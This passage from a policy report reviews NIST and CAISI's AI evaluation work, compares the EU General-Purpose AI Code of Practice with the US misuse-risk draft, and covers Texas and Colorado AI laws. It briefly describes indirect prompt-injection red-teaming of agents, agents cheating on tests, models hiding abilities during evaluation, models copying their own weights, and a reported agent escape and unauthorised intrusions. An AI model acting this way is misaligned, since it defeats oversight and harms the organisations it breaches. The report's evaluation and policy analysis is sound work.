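| Test frontier models for national security risks | Guidelines on assessing dual-use foundation models | CAISI tests models itself |
| Build an "evaluations ecosystem" | Evaluation initiative, testbeds and guidelines for agencies | Mostly continued, with testbeds left to other agencies |
| Consider a guideline and benchmark for detecting deepfakes in evidence | Report and guidance on synthetic content | Narrowed to the legal system |
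| Strengthen screening of DNA orders, and test models for biological risks | Technical work on DNA screening | NIST has a named role only in testing models |
| Include AI in incident-response standards | None, though the Generative AI Profile covered incident records | New |
| Write standards for high-security AI data centres | None, though the secure development profile covered model theft | New |
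| Promote US approaches in standards bodies | Plan for global engagement on standards | Continued, with more emphasis on countering China |
| Assess Chinese models for censorship and party talking points | None | New |

The plan calls for a "hackathon", which CAISI would help organise, in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. It does not include requests for red-teaming guidelines, advice on watermarks and labels, or reports from developers of powerful models.

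### Testing models directly

The 2023 order required NIST to write guidance that developers could use to test their own models. AISI had also tested models itself, including one it tested jointly with its British counterpart before the model's release, according to NIST's list of the centre's news. The Action Plan made such testing a central task.

By March 2026, CAISI had an agreement with the federal purchasing agency and agreements with leading developers that gave it access to their models before and after release. The developers' agreements also waived terms of service so that CAISI could try to break the models' safeguards. AISI had recommended such waivers in the misuse-risk draft.

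CAISI also built an automated red-teaming system for AI agents. CAISI tests whether agents are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, such as an email with a hidden instruction to forward confidential files. The tests run in a replica of Google's office software that CAISI filled with thousands of realistic files. The system uses an evolutionary search, in which it tries many attacks, keeps the most successful, varies them and tries again. The effort needed to find a working attack shows how hard the model is to exploit. A fixed list of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt.

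In the slides, NIST reported that Chinese models were much more vulnerable to these attacks than US ones. CAISI is also responsible for promoting US AI, so it has an interest in that result. CAISI has published code from its hijacking tests, which lets outsiders check part of the work.

How the government uses the results is less clear. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, found that several evaluations of Chinese models had been published by 27 August 2026, but found no public record of how agencies used those evaluations in purchasing or in protecting infrastructure.

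### The other tasks

To support the evaluation ecosystem, the plan called for guidelines to help federal agencies test AI for their own purposes, which partly revived the 2023 order's assignment to help agencies manage their AI. The plan also called for CAISI to hold meetings for agencies and researchers at least twice a year. NIST counted a series of public webinars towards these meetings, but a webinar with more than 1,700 registrants is unlikely to serve the same purpose as a working meeting of evaluators. In July 2026, NIST added an evaluation platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Developers cannot train their models on the answers if they cannot see the test data.

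The work on synthetic media builds on Guardians of Forensic Evidence, a NIST programme that evaluates deepfake detection. Forensic examiners lack standard guidelines and have little reason to trust tools that nobody has independently compared. NIST planned to form a pilot group of experts early in 2026 and to release a first kit of tools, data and benchmarks that September. This could help a court decide whether a recording is genuine, but it would not advance the original goal of helping the public recognise authentic government photographs and videos.

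On biosecurity, the plan repeated the DNA-screening rule for federally funded scientists and called for enforcing it instead of relying on voluntary attestation. The White House science office was to arrange for DNA-synthesis companies to share information about suspicious customers. By late August 2026, the Wilson Center had found no such arrangement and no replacement for the 2024 screening framework, which still applied to federal funding for the life sciences.

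Incident response was a newer subject for NIST's AI work. The plan prompted NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026 and the report on that workshop in November. NIST has also published a first draft of SP 800-239, which analyses security threats and gaps in data centres.

NIST also began a profile for organisations that use AI, a group the secure development profile had largely left out. National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026) describes the draft of 16 December 2025, which combines NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework with ideas from the AI RMF. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and resisting attacks that use AI. A hospital with a transcription tool could use it to list its AI systems and the data they receive, name a person responsible for what each system does, and add AI terms to supplier contracts. The draft ranks its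 items from 1 to 3 by priority. NIST planned to use comments to prepare a fuller public draft.

### The revision of the AI RMF

Under the plan, NIST was to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". As of December 2026, NIST appears not to have published a revision. In March, it listed one among its upcoming work. In June, NIST wrote on its framework page that version 1.0 "is being revised", and in August the online text of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) still carried a notice that a new version was in progress.

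The deletions might change the framework less than the instruction suggests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the AI RMF does not specifically mention misinformation. NIST's advice on misinformation is in the Generative AI Profile, which the plan does not mention. NIST could follow the instruction literally and leave that advice unchanged, or treat the profile as part of the framework and rewrite much of it.

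NIST could not stop addressing bias entirely, because the 2020 Act requires it to support work on detecting bias. It could still stop discussing workforce diversity at AI companies, which that requirement does not cover.

Meanwhile, NIST has continued to build on version 1.0 of the AI RMF. On 7 April 2026, it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. The profile will only offer operators practices "to consider", whereas the guidelines planned under the 2023 order could have become mandatory.

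### AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4

NIST also added three documents to the series that began with AI 800-1, the draft on misuse risk. They cover how to test and monitor AI, while AI 800-1 also covers what a developer should do about a dangerous result.

AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a set of tasks and scores its answers. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on a first draft until 31 March 2026. The draft offers preliminary practices for language models and agents, intended to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. An evaluation is valid if it measures what the evaluator claims it measures. CAISI has separately published research on one threat to validity, agents that cheat on tests. AI 800-2 partly fulfils the 2023 order's assignment to produce guidance on evaluating AI capabilities, and it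 would help with the less resource-intensive tests that AISI recommended running first in the misuse-risk draft. It does not cover tests that rely on people, such as uplift studies or red-teaming by experts.

AI 800-3, which covers statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on a wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 160 of 200 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. But if the 200 questions are a random sample from a much larger set, its accuracy on the larger set could plausibly be from 74% to 86%. Another model that scored 82% on the same sample might be no more accurate on the larger set.

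NIST suggests estimating such figures with generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the chance *p* that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

**log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty**

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. If its ability is 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. The evaluator treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population and estimates them together with the model's ability. This can measure uncertainty more precisely than simple averages and show which questions are unusually hard. The method works only if the evaluator's assumptions fit the data. A developer deciding whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one could use AI 800-3 to help separate a real increase in ability from chance, but would still have to decide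 how large an increase matters.

AI 800-4 deals with monitoring after release. According to NIST's summary, it organises findings from practitioner workshops and a review of published research, and identifies current practices and difficulties. It is relevant to the order's request for guidelines on managing dual-use foundation models and to Objective 6 of the misuse-risk draft, but a survey of this kind is only a first step towards telling developers what to monitor.

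None of the three explains how to assemble and run a human red team, as Practice 4.2 of the misuse-risk draft does, or what test result should delay a release. In March 2026, NIST listed guidelines on agent security as forthcoming, after a request for information that drew about 400 responses. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a later NIST draft, covers uplift studies, which the three also omit. NIST numbered it SP 2400-801, outside the AI 800 series, and will take comments until 22 February 2027.

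### The renamed consortium

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. It based the change on the 2020 Act, Trump's January 2025 order and the Action Plan. The consortium has six task groups:

- **Testing standards:** preliminary drafts, called "zero drafts", that NIST will submit to the private bodies that write standards.
- **Annotation:** tools for assessing risks and impacts in NIST's ARIA programme.
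- **Evaluation methods:** gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
- **Bias and limitations of generative AI:** work with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, on misinformation, leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks.
- **Documentation:** templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- **Chemical and biological security:** a group from the old consortium that NIST is restarting.

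NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, said that much of the earlier work would continue and that activity would "resume in earnest" in August. The wording suggests the consortium had done little for some time. Members may publicly describe their participation only in set wording, and NIST asks them to submit outside articles, such as opinion pieces, for clearance. This could discourage members from criticising the work, although it is unclear whether the original agreement was any looser.

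### A change of purpose or the same work under another name?

Journalists who covered the consortium's renaming mostly saw it as a change of purpose. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, described it as "continuing the trend away from safety". The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, contrasted the new emphasis on innovation and adoption with the consortium's original aim of supporting "safe and trustworthy AI". CAISI's new tasks support this reading, since they include opposing foreign regulation and tracking competition with China, neither of which makes a model safer. In early 2026, NIST and the White House science office also organised discussions on what was slowing the adoption of AI in healthcare, finance and education.

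There is more evidence of continuity in the technical work. AISI published its first experiments on hijacking agents in January 2025, and CAISI extended them. NIST kept the AI 800 numbering, the chemical and biological group and the consortium's existing members. One of the new groups studies misinformation, which the White House wanted removed from the AI RMF. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, welcomed the Action Plan's attention to weapons risks, to understanding how models work and to CAISI's role in setting standards.

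Names are weak evidence either way, since an agency can rename a programme to protect it. The misuse-risk draft is better evidence. NIST had the staff and time to write three new documents on measurement, but it did not finish this draft, which tells developers how to limit access to a dangerous model, delay its release or change their plans. Its measurement work therefore continued, while its effort to advise companies on how to act on the results largely stopped. This fits Lutnick's promise not to limit innovators, but it might also reflect a judgement that better tests had to come first, which several commenters on the July 2024 draft would have shared.

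The centre's ability to do either kind of work later came into question. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre, by then called CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre released the uplift draft 16 days later.

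## The EU code of July 2025 compared with the US misuse draft

On 10 July 2025, six months after AISI published its second misuse-risk draft, the European Union published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers much the same subject. Its safety and security chapter describes how developers of the most advanced models should test them, protect them and decide whether to release them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the law behind it, the EU's AI Act, binds companies whether or not they sign. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act.

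### Whom the Code covers

Independent experts wrote the Code in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the safety chapter matters only to the small number of companies whose models carry "systemic risk".

Under the Act, a systemic risk comes specifically from "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products built on a model. Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US order. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the EU threshold.

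Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it gives little detail on how. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) explains that the Code supplies this detail while outside bodies write technical standards. The Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, and promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, and a company that refuses to sign must meet the same duties and show that it does so another way.

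### Ten commitments and four risks

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divide the safety chapter into ten commitments:

1. Write, follow and update a Framework, a document on how the company manages systemic risk.
2. Identify the systemic risks of each model and write scenarios for them.
3. Analyse each risk by testing the model and estimating the probability and severity of harm.
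4. Set criteria for acceptable risk, and proceed only if the model meets them.
5. Add safeguards that withstand attempts to remove or evade them.
6. Protect the model from theft and unauthorised access.
7. Send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report on the risks and safeguards.
8. Give named parts of the company responsibility for systemic risk, with enough staff, money and computing power.
9. Track serious incidents and report them to the authorities.
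10. Keep further records, and publish summaries where necessary.

Every signatory must assess four risks. The first is that a model could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. The second is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to privacy, democratic processes or the environment.

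The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains only Commitment 8 of the code. It separates the people who own a risk from those who oversee it, monitor it and check that the controls work, and it gives companies a detailed checklist.

### Signatories and enforcement

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers are not on the list either, though their absence does not show that they refused to sign.

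The Act's duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary. The Commission can also arrange independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

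The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have done so or to have fined anyone under these rules.

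The European Commission has also opened a confidential channel through which people who work with AI providers can report violations, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). IAPS had asked BIS for something similar in its comments on the US reporting rule.

The 2026 amendments to the Act left this position largely intact. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not amend Articles 51 to 55, so the 10²⁵ presumption and the duties on systemic risk are unchanged. The amendments do extend the AI Office's exclusive authority to many products that a company builds on its own model. They also rewrite Article 56(6), on codes of practice, removing the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU. That power might have extended a code to companies that had not signed it, and its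 removal makes the Code a little less likely to become binding in its own right.

### The two texts point by point

| Subject | EU Code, safety chapter | Second misuse-risk draft |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with binding duties | Voluntary and unfinished |
| Scope and threshold | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Dual-use foundation models, with no computing threshold |
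| Risks | Four named risks, and any other systemic risk the company identifies | Deliberate misuse that harms public safety |
| Acceptable risk | Company sets measurable criteria and may not proceed unless the model meets them | Company considers its own risk tolerance and may modify or delay a release |
| Evaluations | State-of-the-art tests before release, for every identified risk | Tests before release, starting with cheap ones |
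| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Independence is one factor in choosing a red team |
| Weight security | A minimum attacker to defend against, and a list of measures | Protection in proportion to the risk |
| Open-weight models | Same safety commitments; security commitment ends once the weights are public | Consider controlled access first, then work with hosting sites |
| Incident reporting | To the authorities, within two to 15 days | To incident databases and other developers, with no deadline |
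| Documents | Full report to the AI Office, and a public summary where necessary | Regular public reports, and nothing owed to the government |

The U.S. AI Safety Institute accepted that more computation often improves a model, but it set no numerical threshold because such factors, it wrote, have "limited precision" and an uncertain relationship to misuse risk. This is true, and the EU's number is equally imprecise, but a developer can at least calculate it before training.

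The texts differ most on when a risk is acceptable. Under the Code, a company must define measurable tiers for each of the four risks, based on the model's capabilities and including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For biological weapons, a company might place a model in a higher tier if the model doubled the rate at which novices completed a safe laboratory task. The company must describe in its Framework which safeguards each tier requires. It must also leave a safety margin to allow for problems such as gaps in its testing, and may continue only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. The US draft includes a safety margin only as something to "consider".

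The Code does not fix the tiers, so two companies could set different limits for the same danger, as they could under the US draft. But a signatory to the Code has to justify its limit to a regulator that can demand more evidence, and if it later raises the limit, it must explain the change in a log.

The Code has no general equivalent of AISI's restriction to marginal risk, but it lightens some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full risk process. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, except by amounts too small to raise the risk. It would therefore be hard for a developer to use the lighter requirements for a series of steadily stronger models, which the marginal-risk approach handles poorly.

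Both texts recommend getting the best performance out of a model during tests. AISI recommends allowing for the gap between the testers' resources and an attacker's, but the Code requires testers to be at least as able as the attacker to draw out the model's capabilities. Testers must also reduce the chance that the model hides its abilities during a test. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can read the model's answers as well as its scores.

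Outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it qualifies as similarly safe or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. A company that finds nobody must treat the missing outside test as a source of uncertainty. After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. It normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. CDT had urged AISI to encourage developers to open their models to independent evaluators before release, and the Code made much the same idea a commitment.

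The Code specifies which attackers a company must be able to stop from stealing its model weights, which NIST's guidance never did. At a minimum, the company must be able to stop a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with their own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. It must also defend against insiders and any other attackers it expects. Insiders can include AI models that try to copy their own weights, much as the Institute for Security and Technology had proposed to AISI. The listed measures include a register of every copy of the weights, strong encryption and a review at least every six months of who has access. A company may replace a measure with another that achieves the same aim.

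The EU code gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. AISI recommended sharing verified reports of misuse, but a developer could take months to verify one.

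The US draft calls for more public disclosure. AISI recommended that developers regularly publish transparency reports with as much detail as is safe. The Code requires companies to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and lets them remove commercially sensitive information. European officials could learn far more than American ones, but the European public might learn less than Americans would from a developer that followed AISI's advice.

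### An example: an open-weight model at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027 and release its weights worldwide on 1 September. The run is half the US reporting threshold, so even BIS's abandoned rule would not have covered it, but it is five times the EU threshold.

The Act requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP, which in this case means before training starts. If the developer has signed the Code and notifies the Commission on 1 February, the developer must approve its Framework by 1 March and give the AI Office an unredacted copy by 8 March. The Framework would include the developer's risk tiers, the safeguards for each and a forecast of when a model will pass the highest tier the developer's models have reached so far.

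Under the US draft, the developer would look at similar models already in use, write threat profiles before training and plan its safeguards. It would send nothing to the government. If the developer concluded that the model could not perform well at dangerous tasks, the draft would not apply.

The Code requires light tests during training at trigger points that the developer chooses, perhaps after every 10²⁵ FLOP. AISI also recommended tests during training. The Code requires the developer to protect the weights until it publishes them, unless a more capable model is already available for download. This exemption could well apply, since strong open-weight models already exist. Under AISI's "if necessary" wording, the developer might decide not to protect the weights. That would be a mistake if later tests revealed a dangerous ability and the developer cancelled the release, because someone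 might already have stolen them.

Under either text, the developer's hardest decision would come before release. Suppose the model refuses to help with hacking, but testers can remove the refusals with a few hours of further training. AISI advised giving red teams each level of access an attacker might have, which here includes the weights. The developer would then compare the model without its refusals to the tools hackers already use. If the added risk were too great, the developer could modify or delay the release, or offer the model through an online service first.

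Under the Code, the developer would assess all four risks, not just misuse, and bring in outside evaluators. Its safeguards must be robust enough for the way it plans to distribute the model, and its safety margin must allow for people switching those safeguards off. An open-weight developer therefore has to show, in effect, that the model is acceptable with its refusals removed. It may publish the weights only if it can show this, and it must normally send the AI Office its Model Report by 1 September. The office may accept a short interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

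Suppose that in November criminals use an altered copy of the model to break into a hospital network. Under the Code, the developer would have five days after learning of the model's role to send a first report, or two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operation as critical infrastructure. The developer would update the report at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. Under the US draft, the developer would share a verified account with incident databases and other developers, and ask hosting sites to deal with the altered version. Neither text gives the developer a way to recall copies already downloaded.

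### Did the US draft influence the Code?

The final safety chapter does not mention NIST, AISI or the misuse-risk draft, or use AISI's characteristic terms, such as "threat profile" and "marginal risk". It refers companies to a report by RAND, a US research organisation, for guidance on protecting model weights. It also tells them to consider information from bodies such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to which AISI belonged, if the AI Office endorses those bodies for this purpose.

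The final text alone cannot settle the question, because the drafters could have used a source early on and later removed the citation. But the dates limit which US draft each version could have used. Comments on Oliver and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) closed on 15 January 2025, the day AISI released its own second draft. Only the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, and the final version could have drawn on AISI's second draft. The first two drafts of the code could have used only AISI's draft of July 2024.

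The similarities between the two documents include safety margins, protection for outside testers and the suggestion to hold back weights at first. These may come from what companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the measures in the code's third draft with the practices and commitments of leading AI companies. AISI also pointed developers to existing international commitments, and the EU drafters took international approaches into account.

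President Biden's October 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model is a more likely influence on the Code than the US misuse draft. The Code describes weapons risk as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" and cyber risk as including "automated vulnerability discovery", and the definition uses almost the same phrases. Recital 110 of the AI Act, which the Code cites, has similar wording on both subjects and attributes it to "international approaches". The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, a month before AISI's first draft, so the recital's wording cannot have come from the draft.

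Critics of the US draft may have influenced the Code more than the draft itself did. Researchers at GovAI had urged AISI to use capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds, and the Code bases its tiers on capabilities. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair who helped write the Code, worked at GovAI, so at least one drafter probably knew of the US document, but this doesn't show that anyone copied from it.

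### Would following the Code satisfy the US draft?

Mostly. A signatory would identify ways to misuse its model, plan safeguards, protect the weights, test the model, decide on its release and monitor it afterwards. These steps cover six of AISI's seven objectives at least in outline, and often in more detail than AISI recommended. AISI also accepted alternative practices. But a company that did only what the Code requires would leave several gaps:

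- **Abusive images:** AISI's draft covers child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The Code gives them as examples to consider, so a company must act on them under the safety chapter only if it identifies a systemic risk.
- **Timing:** AISI recommended writing threat profiles before training. The Code requires risk scenarios but sets no deadline before training for them.
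- **Outside researchers:** The Code's ban on retaliation protects independent evaluators, but unlike AISI's safe harbour it may not cover a researcher who starts testing uninvited.
- **Bounties:** AISI recommended a bounty programme, which the Code mentions only as one of several ways to monitor a model.
- **Disclosure:** The Code sends the AI Office most of the information that Objective 7 would have companies share with the public and with one another.

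A company that followed the EU code would already have done most of what the US draft recommends, so it could close these gaps easily. Meeting the code after following only the draft would be much harder. A developer that followed every AISI recommendation would still need to assess loss of control and manipulation, find outside evaluators and prepare a report for the AI Office.

### The case for each approach

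Supporters of the Code value a common minimum. A company that spends months on outside tests loses time and money that a rival saves by skipping them, and a legal duty reduces that disadvantage. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle, under which companies should not treat missing evidence as a reason to proceed when the science is too weak to measure a serious risk. CSET called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models, and suggested that it could shape expectations worldwide.

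Opponents answer that the Code turns unsettled science into legal obligations. It often requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, so a company may struggle to know when it has done enough. This lends some support to Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty, as does the Commission's need, more than a year after the Code appeared, to explain who should be responsible for risk. Meta's other complaint, that the Code exceeds the Act, is weaker because a company can comply with the Act in another way without signing the Code.

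The case for the US draft starts from the same uncertainty. AISI warned that benchmark results may not carry over to the real world, that safeguards often break easily, and that controls on physical materials may do more to prevent an attack than anything a developer does. On this view, companies need room to change their methods as the science improves. CDT defended the draft's narrow scope, since it thought it impractical for one document to cover every kind of risk, and praised AISI for insisting on empirical evidence.

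The objection to voluntary guidance is that the company most likely to cause harm is free to ignore it. A developer under commercial pressure can adopt only the inexpensive recommendations and still describe itself as following the draft. NIST has no power to inspect the developer's tests. The EU's approach is stronger on this point if the AI Office has enough skilled staff to challenge what companies submit.

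In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The US draft does not cover such cases, which involved no malicious user. The EU requested information from both companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies. One likely reason is that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exclusion still appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Signatories of the EU code have promised to manage loss of control during development as well, but the Commission can impose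 fines only for breaches of the Act.

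## Use of the guidance in state law, procurement and industry

The EU code is backed by a statute, and the nearest American equivalent is state law. On 22 June 2025, five months after President Trump revoked the 2023 order, the governor of Texas signed an AI law that names the Generative AI Profile, which NIST had written under that order. Colorado had earlier tied a legal duty to the AI RMF, but it repealed the law before the duty took effect. California and New York refer to standards in general and let each developer choose which to use.

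| Law | Operative words | NIST document named | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, HB 149 | "substantially complies with the most recent version" | Generative AI Profile | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 | "reasonable care", which a company could show through a risk programme | AI RMF | Repealed before its duties began |
| California, SB 53 | "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" | None | In force since January 2026 |
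| New York, RAISE Act | Almost the same words as California's | None | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### The Texas defence

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* prohibits people from developing or deploying AI with the intent to do certain things, such as encourage suicide or crime, or unlawfully discriminate against a protected group. It also requires government agencies and healthcare providers to tell people when they use AI in certain ways. Only the state attorney general can sue under the act, but a state agency can suspend a business's licence after a court finds the business in violation.

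Section 552.105(e) protects a defendant that discovers its own violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred;
- testing, including red-teaming;
- following guidelines from state agencies;
- an internal review process, if the defendant also substantially complies with the Generative AI Profile or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework".

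Following NIST's advice is therefore not a defence on its own, because the company must also have found the violation. It needs to have followed the profile only if it found the violation through an internal review. A company that found it through red-teaming has a defence even if it did not follow the profile.

The defence is also of limited use because most of the prohibitions require intent. If a chatbot encourages self-harm but its developer did not intend this, the developer has not broken the rule on self-harm and needs no defence. Worse results for one group do not by themselves prove intentional discrimination. The defence is more useful under the healthcare rule, which does not require intent, or when a company discovers that one of its own teams built something for a forbidden purpose.

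### An example: a missing notice to patients

Suppose a private chain of clinics in Texas uses generative AI to draft treatment plans. It must tell each patient about the AI by the first day of treatment, except in emergencies. In March 2027, the chain's compliance staff review its files and find that one clinic never told 30 patients. The chain informs them and corrects its forms, but one patient complains to the attorney general.

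The attorney general can demand information about the system, including its purpose, its known limitations and how the chain monitors it. If he concludes that the chain broke the law, he must notify it and wait 60 days before suing. He cannot sue if, within that time, the chain corrects the violation, documents how it did so and changes its policies to prevent another.

Whether a late notice cures a failure to give a timely one is debatable. If a court decided that it did not, the penalty would be $80,000 to $200,000 per violation. The act does not specify whether each patient counts separately. If they did, the chain could owe $2.4 million to $6 million, or $300,000 to $360,000 if the court considered the violations curable but the chain had failed to cure them.

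To use the defence, the chain would first produce dated records showing that its own review had discovered the problem. It would then have to show that it substantially complied with the profile. As evidence of compliance, it could cite its work on legal requirements under Govern 1.1, its tests of the drafting tool, and its incident records, which contain the details that GV-4.3-002 suggests.

The second step is much harder to predict, because the profile has 212 suggested actions and no required minimum, and the Texas act does not define substantial compliance. The attorney general could list the actions the chain had ignored, and the chain could reply that NIST expects organisations to choose the actions that suit them. NIST marked a minimum set of actions in its April 2024 draft but later dropped it. That set would have given a court a shorter list to check.

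The chain would have had an easier case if a patient had complained to the clinic first, because the defence for violations found through feedback does not depend on the profile. The section does not expressly require a defendant to have fixed what it found. But a court might be reluctant to excuse a company that found a violation and let it continue, especially since the act has separate rules on cures. No court appears to have interpreted the defence yet.

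### What happens in Texas if NIST rewrites the profile

The Texas act refers to the "most recent version", so NIST can change the requirements for the defence without a vote in the Texas legislature. That version is currently the July 2024 edition.

Suppose NIST published a new edition on 1 June 2027. The defence has no transition period, so companies that relied on the profile would have to adapt at once. The act also does not specify whether the relevant date is that of the violation, its discovery or the lawsuit. If the attorney general sued the clinics that September, the chain would argue that it could not have followed a document that did not exist when its staff found the missing notices. That reading of the act is fairer, but "substantially complies" is in the present tense, which gives the attorney general some basis for applying the new edition.

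A new edition could make the defence easier or harder to claim. If NIST deleted its advice on misinformation, companies could stop checking for it and keep the defence. If NIST restored a list of minimum actions, a company that had skipped one would find it harder to claim substantial compliance.

Revising the AI RMF alone would not have this effect, because the Texas law names the profile and not the framework it supplements. Colorado's repealed law referred to the latest version of the AI RMF, so the revision NIST is now preparing would have changed what companies there had to consider.

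Renaming the profile could also cause a dispute. The Texas act quotes its full title, which begins with "Artificial Intelligence", and US agencies now use "super intelligence" in official names. A court would probably accept a renamed edition as a new version of the same document. If NIST withdrew the profile without replacing it, the July 2024 edition would arguably remain the most recent one NIST had published. In either case, a company could avoid the dispute by following another recognised framework.

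### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Colorado made broader use of NIST's work. Its AI Act of May 2024 covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as whether someone gets a job or a loan. According to a summary by the law firm Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), companies that used these systems had to take "reasonable care", which they could demonstrate by running a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF. The programme was a legal duty in Colorado, whereas Texas companies can ignore NIST unless they want the defence. Colorado companies could base their programme on the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 instead of the AI RMF.

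The duties were to begin on 1 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement*, but legislators postponed them to 30 June. Opponents then challenged the act in federal court, and Attorney General Philip Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer (Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which had passed the House 57–6 and the Senate 34–1, LawFuel reported.

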